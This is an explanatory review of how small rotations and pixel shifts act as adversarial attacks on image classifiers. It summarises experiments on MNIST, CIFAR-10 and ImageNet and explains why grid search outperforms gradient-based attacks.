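# Small rotations and translations as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

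## What a small rotation or shift does to an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "Tibetan terrier". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from pictures that people have labelled. Many of these networks change their answer when a picture is rotated by a few degrees or shifted sideways by a few pixels, although a person would give both versions the same label. Choosing the rotation or shift to cause the mistake is an adversarial attack, and it is easy to carry out because the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) gives the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports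 a match.

A network computes a probability for every possible label and predicts the label with the highest probability. The loss measures how bad those probabilities are, given the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker raises it by changing the image and leaving the weights fixed.

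*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example for a picture x and a classifier C as a picture x′ that looks similar to x but for which C(x′) differs from C(x). The similarity condition is hard to apply because nobody has a formula for "looks similar".

Most of the experiments use three datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually resize to 224 or 299 pixels a side. A three-pixel shift therefore moves a CIFAR-10 image by about a tenth of its width, but an ImageNet image by only about a hundredth.

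### Moving the pixels

Put the origin at the centre of the picture. Rotating by an angle θ and then shifting by (δu, δv) sends the pixel at (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′), where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The angle θ and the horizontal and vertical shifts fully describe the change. A rotation is, in effect, a shift that grows with distance from the centre. With θ = 5° and no shift, a pixel at (100, 0), measured from the centre, moves to about (99.6, 8.7), while a pixel ten pixels from the centre moves by less than one pixel. At the edge of a 224-pixel image, a 1° rotation moves a pixel by about two pixels.

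Positions like (99.6, 8.7) do not exist on a pixel grid, so software has to interpolate. It does so backwards. For each pixel of the new picture it undoes the shift and the rotation, finds the point (x, y) in the old picture where that pixel came from, and works out a value there. (Going forwards would leave holes where no old pixel happens to land.) Engstrom and colleagues borrowed the routine of Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, which uses bilinear interpolation:

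$$V = \sum_{n,m} U_{nm}\, \max(0,\, 1-|x-m|)\, \max(0,\, 1-|y-n|)$$

Here U with the indices n and m is the old value in row n and column m. Only the four pixels around the point get a weight above zero. For the point x = 10.3, y = 20.6, the pixels in columns 10 and 11 of row 20 get weights 0.28 and 0.12, and the pixels in the same columns of row 21 get 0.42 and 0.18. A cruder method copies the value of the nearest pixel.

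Both methods distort the image. Bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs detail. For example, a pattern of alternating one-pixel-wide black and white columns becomes uniform grey when shifted by half a pixel. Copying the nearest pixel keeps the contrast but leaves slanted edges jagged. A network's response to a rotated image may therefore be partly a response to the resampling. Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, so they are a cleaner test than rotations.

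### What comes in at the edge

Shifting an image to the right leaves an empty strip on the left, which experimenters have filled in different ways. For example, a row of five pixels might have the values 3 5 7 8 9 and come from a scene in which the next pixel to the left has the value 2.

| Kind of shift, one pixel to the right | New row |
| --- | --- |
| Black filling | 0 3 5 7 8 |
| Reflected filling (mirror on the picture's edge) | 3 3 5 7 8 |
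| Cyclic shift | 9 3 5 7 8 |
| Crop shift (real surrounding scene) | 2 3 5 7 8 |

Engstrom and colleagues mostly filled the empty areas with black. A rotation also pushes the corners out of view, so the classifier might fail because of the lost content. To test this, they placed each picture on a larger black canvas so that nothing left the frame, and the attacks still worked. They also tried reflected borders. Networks trained with one kind of filling lost a good deal of accuracy under the other, so networks learn from the border too, even if a person barely notices it.

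Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, used several protocols. In one, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random inside a 224-pixel frame, and moved it by one pixel. They filled the rest of the frame with black or with a crude inpainting that gives each empty pixel a weighted average of its neighbours. This keeps the whole photograph in both versions, but the frame looks odd. In another protocol, they moved a cropping window within the original photograph. The result looks natural, but the image loses a thin strip of content at one edge and gains one at the opposite edge.

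In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) argue for the crop shift because it matches what happens when a camera turns slightly about its optical centre: one strip of the scene leaves the view and another enters on the opposite side. They resize an ImageNet photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a 224 by 224 window. The window has 33 possible positions in each direction, so one photograph yields 1,089 slightly different pictures.

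In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave on the right come back on the left. No camera produces such a shift, but theorists like it because it loses nothing, so sliding back undoes it exactly, and because it lets a finite image behave like an endlessly repeating one. Michaeli and colleagues therefore state their guarantees for cyclic shifts. These guarantees do not carry over to crop shifts, where the original and shifted images contain different things.

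Michaeli and colleagues point out that a camera in continuous motion almost never shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels. To define a fractional shift without an arbitrary choice of interpolation, they take the one continuous signal that passes through all the pixel values and has no detail finer than the pixel grid can represent, then shift it and sample it again. Bilinear interpolation roughly approximates this. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the idea to vision transformers, with both half-pixel and whole-pixel shifts.

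### Why pixel distance misjudges a shift

Most research on adversarial examples gets around the missing formula for "looks similar" by using an Lp norm. Subtract one picture from the other, call the differences at the individual pixels d₁, d₂ and so on, and compute

$$\|d\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |d_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When p = 2, the Lp distance between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single difference in pixel values dominates, and in the limit the distance equals that difference. This limit is called the maximum norm, or L∞. An attacker constrained by an Lp distance may change every pixel, as long as the distance from the original image stays below a small bound.

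One example is an image of a vertical edge, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The image is shifted one pixel to the right, and the empty column on the left is filled with black.

```
before           after
0 0 0 1 1 1      0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1      0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1      0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1      0 0 0 0 1 1
```

The shift has turned one column from white to black. The L1 distance is 4, the L2 distance is 2, and the maximum norm is 1, its largest possible value. In the maximum norm, the shifted edge is as far from the original as its photographic negative would be. Faint noise that adds or subtracts 0.03 at every pixel has a maximum norm of only 0.03. Two pictures look alike when the norm of their difference is small, but they can also look alike when it is large, so a defence against small-norm noise does not guarantee protection against this shift.

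L2 distance can also fail to distinguish small moves from large ones. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the example of an object on a black background. Once the object no longer overlaps its old position, the L2 distance stops growing, so a slight vertical move that clears the old position gives the same L2 distance as a long move with a large rotation. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure distance along the path of gradually transformed images.

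Small shifts also change much of the eye's input. *How Does Our Visual System Achieve Shift and Size Invariance?* (Wiskott, 2003) gives the example of looking at a zebra and moving the gaze by the width of one stripe. Many retinal sensors flip from low to high or the reverse, but the zebra looks the same. People's tolerance of shifts has limits, though. In experiments that Wiskott reviews, moving line drawings of ordinary objects by 4.8 degrees of visual angle made no significant difference to how fast people named them, but people recognised random dot patterns noticeably worse after a move of 2.4 degrees. One possible reason is that people tolerate shifts better when they are looking at familiar things. ImageNet photographs mostly show familiar things, and the shifts considered here are tiny, so it is safe to assume that people would recognise the objects just as well after the shift.

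### The parts of a network that matter for shifts

A convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters to the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, for example 3 by 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the same weights by the pixels they cover and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero, and the next layer filters the resulting feature maps.

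Layers also shrink the maps to save computation. A layer with stride s keeps only every s-th position in each direction. Pooling replaces a small neighbourhood, say 2 by 2, with its maximum or average, and usually comes with a stride. Near the end, many CNNs use global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all positions. A last layer turns these averages into probabilities.

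Two properties say how such a network ought to behave. Write τ for a shift. A function f is shift-equivariant if f(τ(x)) = τ(f(x)), so that moving the input moves the output along with it. A function g is shift-invariant if g(τ(x)) = g(x), so that moving the input changes nothing. Convolution is equivariant (edges aside), since the same weights apply everywhere. Global average pooling is invariant, since an average does not depend on where the values sit. Michaeli and colleagues put the two together in one line:

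$$g(f(\tau(x))) = g(\tau(f(x))) = g(f(x))$$

The first step uses the equivariance of f and the second uses the invariance of g. A CNN with a stride of one throughout and global average pooling at the end is therefore invariant. Azulay and Weiss stress that this holds for any image, including those unlike any in its training set.

The argument fails for real CNNs because they have strides. At a stride of two, moving the input by two pixels moves the thinned-out map by one. Moving the input by one pixel has no matching shift on that map, because the layer keeps a different half of the positions in that direction, and fine detail can change as a result (this is aliasing). The argument never applied to rotation, because a filter for vertical edges responds differently to a tilted one. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) confirms this by experiment.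 Networks with extra global average pooling coped better with shifts than the baseline but had no advantage on rotated or rescaled pictures.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to CNNs, begin by cutting the picture into square patches. A 224 × 224 picture cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a common size, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers and typically adds a code for the patch's position. Layers of attention then update each list with a weighted mixture of all the lists, with weights that depend on the lists themselves. Cutting the picture into patches amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, the cuts stay where they are, so every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other.

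### From the neocognitron to the first failures

Researchers hoped that layers of this kind would make recognition independent of position even before CNNs existed. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network with two alternating kinds of cell. S-cells detected features, and all the cells in one plane shared the same weights, which amounts to convolution. C-cells responded if at least one S-cell in their neighbourhood did, an early form of pooling. The planes shrank with depth, from 16 by 16 cells at the input to 10 by 10, 6 by 6, and finally a single cell.

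Fukushima trained a simulated version on five digit patterns, 0 to 4, on a grid of 256 pixels, and reported in 1980 that the response of the last layer was "not affected by the pattern's position at all". Azulay and Weiss quote almost the same words from a 1982 paper by Fukushima and Sei Miyake as the explicit statement of what convolution was supposed to achieve. In 1980 nobody had proved the claim for networks in general, and the design already included the thinning-out that invalidates the one-line argument above. With ten digits instead of five, small changes in the parameters or in how the patterns were presented critically affected how well the network did.

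Thirty-five years later, Fawzi and Frossard trained plain CNNs of up to three layers on CIFAR-10 and searched for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and rescaling that would change the label. For images of average or below-average robustness, they could hardly tell the original from the version that fooled the three-layer network. That network was weak, with an error of 22.7% on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues credit the two with first observing that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their own study used stronger classifiers and measured how much the shifts δu and δv and the rotation θ could reduce accuracy without rescaling.

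## Worst-case search experiments: how far accuracy falls

Engstrom and colleagues released their study in 2017 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They set limits on how far a picture may turn and move, and tried a fixed grid of combinations within those limits on every test picture. A picture counted as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at every point of the grid. The share of pictures that pass is the network's adversarial accuracy. For a set S of transformations and n test pictures x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, it is

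$$A(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : C(T(x_i)) = y_i \ \text{ for every } T \in S \,\}$$

where C is the classifier and # counts the pictures that meet the condition. Enlarging S can only lower A(S), since every picture then has more chances to fail. A search over some of the transformations in a range therefore gives an upper limit on the accuracy over the whole range. Every failure it finds is real, and every failure it misses makes the network look more robust than it is.

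### The networks and the grid

For MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues took a small CNN from a software tutorial and changed its final layers to end in global average pooling. For CIFAR-10, they used a residual network (ResNet), a type of CNN in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer version. They did not change the ordinary training procedures.

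The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it by up to roughly a tenth of its width in each direction. The shift limit was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels (8%) on ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. The grid had 31 angles, 2° apart, and five values for each of the two shifts, giving 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations. The shift values were 1.5 pixels apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

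The limit on rotation is much looser than the limit on shifts. A 30° rotation moves the average pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by about six pixels, twice as far as the largest sideways shift allowed. So the experiment can't show whether networks handle rotations worse than shifts of the same size.

### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the "black canvas" rows, the researchers both trained and tested on pictures with the wide black margin.

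| Network | Unaltered | One random transformation | Worst of 775 | Worst shift, no rotation | Worst rotation, no shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 | 89.8 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, no random crops | 90.3 | 54.6 | 1.9 | 46.1 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.8 | 70.2 | 6.6 | 83.4 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas, no random crops | 89.7 | 52.9 | 1.2 | 47.9 | 9.5 |
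| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, no random crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 | 45.2 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.6 | 46.6 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| ImageNet, black canvas, no random crops | 66.3 | 38.7 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 11.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the network misclassifies at least one version on the grid of almost every photograph. The MNIST result is more surprising, because the network is nearly perfect on ordinary digits and handles most random transformations well. Shifts alone lower its accuracy by about 10 points and rotations alone by about 28, but the full grid lowers it by 73. So there must be at least a third of the digits that the network classifies correctly under every pure shift and every pure rotation on the grid, but misclassifies under some combination of the two. On ImageNet, the losses from shifts alone (16 points) and rotations alone (31 points) add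 up to about the joint loss of 45.

Programmers usually crop each CIFAR-10 or ImageNet training picture at a slightly different position every time the network sees it, which gives the network some practice with shifts. When Engstrom and colleagues left this out (the "no random crops" rows), accuracy under the worst shift fell from 66% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 45% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, by two and five points respectively, which explains only a small part of the difference. Worst-case accuracy under rotation dropped too, even though random cropping does not rotate the pictures.

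Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) found similar drops in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They ran the 775-point grid on a 32-layer ResNet with ordinary training and averaged the results over five training runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.1% to 9.5%. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, it fell from 70.2% to 5.1%, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 95.5% to 18.9%. The 9.5% on CIFAR-10 is several points above the 2.8% that Engstrom and colleagues measured, so the exact number depends on the network.

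### How much of the grid fools a picture

Adversarial accuracy does not measure how often a network fails in use. Suppose a network had a 1% chance of misclassifying each transformed version of a picture, independently of the others. The chance of it classifying all 775 versions correctly would be 0.99⁷⁷⁵, so its adversarial accuracy would be about 0.04% even though it was right 99% of the time.

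Failures tend to concentrate on certain images. The MNIST network misclassifies about 6% of randomly transformed digits. If those failures were spread evenly and independently, hardly any digit would be classified correctly at every grid point, yet 26% are. The other 74% account for the failures, so each of these vulnerable digits fails on very roughly 8% of the allowed range on average. Engstrom and colleagues also counted failures on the grid directly and found that about 10% of the digits the network labels correctly when unaltered fail at a fifth or more of the grid points.

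They describe a general pattern in which most images have only a few harmful transformations and a sizeable minority have many. That fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where a single random transformation produces a wrong label 39% of the time, so an attacker barely needs to search.

The column for random transformations is a better guide to everyday failure than the worst-case column, but it probably still overstates the failure rate. In the random test, every angle up to 30° was equally likely, whereas people holding a camera produce many small tilts and few large ones.

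The angles that cause errors fall in separate ranges, with correct answers in between. Engstrom and colleagues found this by marking every angle at which the network failed on 50 random pictures from each dataset. For example, the network might classify a picture correctly at 6°, fail at 10° and be correct again at 16°. Yang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture that their network classifies correctly at most angles on the grid but misclassifies as an airplane at one of them.

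Robustness is hard to summarise because the failures are scattered across angles. A picture that passes at 30° may still fail at 12°, so testing only the two extremes is not enough. Finding the smallest harmful angle is not enough either, because some larger angles may be harmless. A grid can also miss a narrow range of failures between its points.

### Whether lost content is to blame

Accuracy under the worst-case rotation and translation in the full grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when a black canvas around each image kept all of it in the frame. Lost image content therefore can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

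On CIFAR-10, the canvas substantially reduced the harm from shifts only when the network was trained with random crops. The worst shift lowered that network's accuracy to 66% in the ordinary setting and 83% on the canvas. Without random crops in training, the figures were 46% and 48%, so preserving the content that a shift would otherwise remove made little difference. The larger gain with random crops is more likely due to the training itself, because random cropping on a canvas is very close to the shifts used in the test.

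On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst shift was 28% with the black canvas and 60% without it, and it is unclear why. The networks were retrained for the canvas and the setting is unusual, so the result may apply more to pictures in black frames than to photographs in general.

The black filling might itself cause some of the errors, since photographs don't normally have black wedges in their corners. Engstrom and colleagues tested this only on CIFAR-10, by filling the gaps with reflections of the image instead. The network's worst-case accuracy over the grid was 5.4% with reflection and 8.1% with black filling. In the main experiment, accuracy with black filling was 2.8%. They do not explain the discrepancy, but it hardly matters because all three figures are so low.

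### Whether the grid is too coarse

Because a grid can miss failures, Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 7,500 transformations, using ten values each for the horizontal and vertical shifts and 75 for the angle. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points lower than with the 775-transformation grid. On CIFAR-10, for example, one network's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 68.3%.

They ran this check only on networks they trained to withstand rotations and shifts, whose predictions probably vary less from one angle to the next. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no accuracy left to lose, so the check matters little for them. It matters more for ImageNet, where accuracy over the coarse grid was 31% and the grid skips every shift between 0 and 12 pixels.

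*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares a grid search with an adaptive search on ImageNet. The adaptive search program, GeoRobust, treats the allowed angles, shifts and changes of scale as a box. It tests the centre, cuts the box into thirds, and tests the centres of the new pieces. At each centre it records the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong. GeoRobust then keeps dividing the pieces that could still contain a lower margin, including both large unexplored pieces and small ones near the worst point so far.

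GeoRobust and a grid search both lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74% to 46% when rotation, shift and scale were combined, while random sampling lowered it to 49%. For shifts alone, GeoRobust lowered it to 57% and the grid search to 59%. The close agreement between two quite different searches suggests that a reasonably large grid finds most of the possible drop in accuracy, though it doesn't show that 775 points are enough.

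Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, avoided the problem by testing every distinct picture that rotation can produce. This is possible if the software copies the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. As the angle grows, each pixel moves along a circle, and the picture changes only when some pixel crosses the halfway line between two grid positions. For a 224 × 224 picture, rotations between −2° and 2° give at most 95,496 distinct results. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change gradually with the angle, so this method can't be used in the same form.

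### Whether 30 degrees is small

Most people can name the object in a photograph tilted by 30°, though they will notice the tilt. There is no fixed rule for how large a transformation must be to excuse a classifier's mistake. Yang and colleagues suggest asking people to label rotated pictures and finding the range of angles over which their reaction times stay about the same. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits by judgement and published no separate results for smaller angles such as 5° or 10°.

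When Wang and colleagues limited rotations to 20°, rotation alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 74% to 58%, a loss of 16 points. In the earlier experiment, with a limit of 30°, a ResNet-50 lost 31 points. The networks had different weights, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about half of the loss from rotation on ImageNet may come from angles above 20°. The loss from shifts was nearly the same in both experiments, as expected given their similar limits (22.4 pixels of 224, against 24 of 299).

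They also tested 18 ImageNet classifiers under tighter limits, with combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes of scale of up to 10%. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 10.6% for the weakest, ResNet-34, and from 85.6% to 65.6% for the strongest, a large vision transformer called BEiT.

Pei, Cao and colleagues set far tighter limits, testing six ImageNet networks on every distinct rotation within 2° and on 400 whole-pixel shifts of up to 10 pixels. For each picture, ResNet-50 failed on an average of about 9,758 rotations, around a tenth of the total, and 19 of the 400 shifts. VGG-19, an older CNN, failed on about 25,300 rotations, and Xception, another CNN, failed on 197 shifts, nearly half.

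These numbers are averages over ten pictures, because checking all the rotations of one picture took VGG-19 about 12 minutes. An average of 19 harmful shifts could come from one picture with 190 and nine pictures with none. The experiment therefore shows that failures exist within 2° and 10 pixels, and that a single picture can have thousands of them, but it gives no usable estimate of the share of pictures affected. Copying the nearest pixel also leaves jagged edges, which may cause some of the failures.

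*Alias-Free ViT* gives newer figures for small shifts. The researchers tested 169 cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, in whole-pixel steps, and another 169 of up to three pixels, in half-pixel steps. Worst-case accuracy fell by 25% for a very small standard vision transformer and by 14% for a somewhat larger one. These are relative losses, so a network that started at 80% would end at 60% or 69%. The losses are much smaller than those on CIFAR-10, but a cyclic shift removes nothing from the picture, and nobody would notice a move of a few pixels.

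Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects and changed one aspect of the pose at a time. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, could misclassify an object after a rotation of as little as 8.02°, or after a shift of 2 pixels horizontally or 4.5 pixels vertically. Rotating an object in three dimensions can hide one side of it and reveal another, so the 8.02° figure isn't directly comparable with the angles above, which describe flat rotations of the image.

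Accuracy still falls in the tighter tests, but by less. The 3% figure for CIFAR-10 comes from a permissive test in which the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it at the same time. For ImageNet networks, when shifts are limited to a few pixels, a loss of between a tenth and a quarter of their accuracy is probably a more realistic estimate, though the evidence for that range comes from only two transformers.

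### One transformation for all pictures

A grid is practical because a rotation and two shifts have only three parameters. With more kinds of change, there are soon too many combinations to try them all. Volpi and Murino (2019) had this problem in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, which tested changes of colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not rotations or shifts. Counting each strength separately, they had 211 possible changes for MNIST. A sequence of three allows 211³, or about 9.4 million, combinations, and they had to test each one they tried on a whole set of pictures.

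The simpler method draws sequences at random and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. The other, which imitates evolution, starts with ten random sequences and measures the network's accuracy under each. It picks parents from these, favouring those that give the lowest accuracy, and makes a new sequence by joining the beginning of one parent to the end of another. Each step of the new sequence has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random change. The cycle then repeats with the new sequences.

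On MNIST, random search with 10,000 draws lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 16.0%. Evolutionary search lowered it to 12.2%, counting the most damaging result of six runs of 1,000 trials each. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with sequences of five changes, where accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.4% under random search and to 56.5% under evolutionary search, although the evolutionary result varied a lot between networks. A widely used face detector found 88% of faces in the original pictures, 52% after random search and 17% after evolutionary search.

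Volpi and Murino had no automatic check that a person could still recognise the altered pictures, which they acknowledge as a weakness. They relied instead on mild changes and short sequences. In the face pictures, the detector tended to fail when features such as the nose were hard to see, so some of those failures may be excusable.

Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker choose a new transformation for every picture, whereas Volpi and Murino looked for the one sequence of transformations that lowers accuracy most when applied to every picture. A shared transformation can never lower accuracy more than choosing the worst one for each picture from the same set. The shared case is more relevant to a crookedly mounted camera, which tilts every picture by the same amount.

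If every CIFAR-10 picture is rotated by the same angle, the rotation results imply that accuracy at the worst angle is between about a quarter and three quarters. The network classifies 24.7% of the pictures correctly at all 31 angles on the grid, so its accuracy at any one of those angles is at least 24.7%. Its accuracy averages 75.4% over random angles up to 30°, so at least one angle must give an accuracy of 75.4% or lower.

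## Attacker comparisons: why grid search beats gradient methods

A grid search tries combinations of rotation and shift in a fixed order, without using earlier results to choose later ones. Pixel-noise attacks usually compute the gradient of the loss, take a small step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and repeat. These attacks are called first-order because they use only first derivatives. Engstrom and colleagues tried a first-order attack with rotations and shifts, and it did worse than ten random guesses on every network they tested.

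### The gradient of the loss with respect to an angle

An attacker who adds pixel noise can follow the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker who rotates and shifts can change only θ, δu and δv, and so needs to know how each of these changes the pixels. Bilinear interpolation makes this possible, because a new pixel's value V changes continuously with the point (x, y) from which the software samples the old picture. For the earlier example of x = 10.3, y = 20.6, differentiating the interpolation formula gives

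$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} = 0.4\,(U_{20,11}-U_{20,10}) + 0.6\,(U_{21,11}-U_{21,10})$$

This is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels. The sampling point itself depends on the angle. With positions measured from the centre of the picture, undoing the shift and the rotation gives

$$x = (u'-\delta u)\cos\theta + (v'-\delta v)\sin\theta, \qquad y = -(u'-\delta u)\sin\theta + (v'-\delta v)\cos\theta$$

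and so ∂x/∂θ = y and ∂y/∂θ = −x, with the angle in radians. The chain rule then adds up the effects of all the pixels:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\left(y_i\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i} - x_i\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial y_i}\right)$$

Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network also used in training, gives the factor ∂L/∂Vᵢ. The gradients with respect to the shifts are computed the same way. For δu, the coordinate derivatives are ∂x/∂δu = −cos θ and ∂y/∂δu = sin θ.

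When a sampling point crosses a row or column of the pixel grid, a different set of four pixels determines its value, and the slope can jump. The slope has no single value exactly on the grid, so Jaderberg and colleagues use a sub-gradient in place of the derivative. In an unaltered picture, every sampling point lies exactly on the grid.

The slope also depends on only four pixels, so it is a poor guide to what happens a few pixels away. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) replaces it with a linear approximation based on several samples, which lets gradient steps align two images that start further apart. This might help an attacker too, but it would not remove any irregularity in the classifier's own response.

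### Three attackers

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the transformation for a picture, all with the same limits on angle and shift.

```
Grid search
  for each of the 775 combinations of angle and shifts:
      transform the picture and run the classifier
      if the label is wrong, stop: the attack has succeeded

Worst-of-10
  draw 10 combinations at random within the limits
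  transform the picture with each and run the classifier
  keep the one on which the classifier does worst

Gradient attack
  draw one combination at random within the limits
  repeat 200 times:
      compute the gradient of the loss for the angle and shifts
      step uphill, with a step size of 1% of each range
      if a value has left its limits, move it back to the limit
```

The gradient attacker needs the network's weights, while the other two need only its outputs. The table shows accuracy, in percent, under each attack and under a single random transformation.

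| Network | Unaltered | One random | Worst of 10 | 200 gradient steps | Grid of 775 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, no random crops | 90.3 | 54.6 | 15.0 | 52.3 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, no random crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 55.9 | 16.5 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. The gradient attack starts from a random transformation, so the steps themselves lowered accuracy almost no further. On an ImageNet network trained on random rotations and translations, accuracy was 66.0% on unaltered images, 66.1% under the gradient attack, and 32.9% under grid search.

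On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack was, oddly, slightly weaker than a random draw. An attack that kept the most damaging point along its path could never do worse than its starting point, so this one probably kept only the last point, which may explain some of the gap. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) points out another weakness, which is that a high loss is related to a wrong label but doesn't guarantee one. In his own searches, he ranks any transformation that produces a wrong label above any that doesn't, and uses the loss only to break ties.

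More starting points would help the gradient attacker, but each one adds 400 passes through the network, one forward and one backward for each of 200 steps. Two runs would take 800 passes, slightly more than the grid's 775.

### Low peaks and flat ground

To see why the gradient attack fails, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against the rotation angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient ascent from a random point will usually stop at a low peak, where the classifier may still be right.

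The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat areas. Cross-entropy probably explains some of the flatness. If the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9999, the loss is 0.0001, and at 0.99 it is still only 0.01. The gradient is nearly zero across a range of angles where the network stays that confident.

By contrast, the starting point matters little for gradient attacks that use pixel noise. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that restarted from many points within the allowed noise. The attacks reached many different peaks in the loss, often far apart but similar in height, and the loss levelled off after a few steps.

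Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradient methods do worse than grid search because the attack has so few parameters. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an attacker who changes pixels and gets stuck in one direction can try thousands of others. An attacker who can change only one angle and two shifts has few ways around a dip in the loss.

Suppose a picture fools the classifier only at angles between 7.3° and 9.3°, with no shift. A grid with a point every 2° always hits a band 2° wide, in this case at 8°. Suppose also that the loss slopes up towards the band from 2° away on either side and is flat or bumpy elsewhere. A gradient run from a random angle then succeeds only if it starts within a 6° window of the 60° range, which has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of ten random angles lands in the band is 1 − (58/60)¹⁰, or 29%. The grid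 can miss narrower bands, and would miss one 1° wide about half the time.

Random tries work well when a large share of the possible transformations of a picture fool the classifier. If 20% do, the chance that at least one of ten random tries succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only 2% do, the chance falls to 18%, although a 775-point grid would contain about 15 transformations that succeed. This is why the grid finds many more failures than worst-of-10 on MNIST, where most vulnerable digits fail on only a small part of the range.

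### A newer gradient attack on a landing system

An experiment at Airbus had much the same result with a more refined gradient attack, APGD, which adjusts its own step size as it runs. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a system that finds the four corners of a runway in a photograph and calculates the aircraft's position from them. They rotated 100 photographs, with limits on the angle ranging from 2° to 30°, and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. With the angle as the only parameter, APGD did no better than random search. GeoRobust, the adaptive search that repeatedly divides the range of transformations, found the most failures at every limit.

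When the attacker could also change the contrast, APGD fell behind random search. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, APGD's median error levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing time per image.

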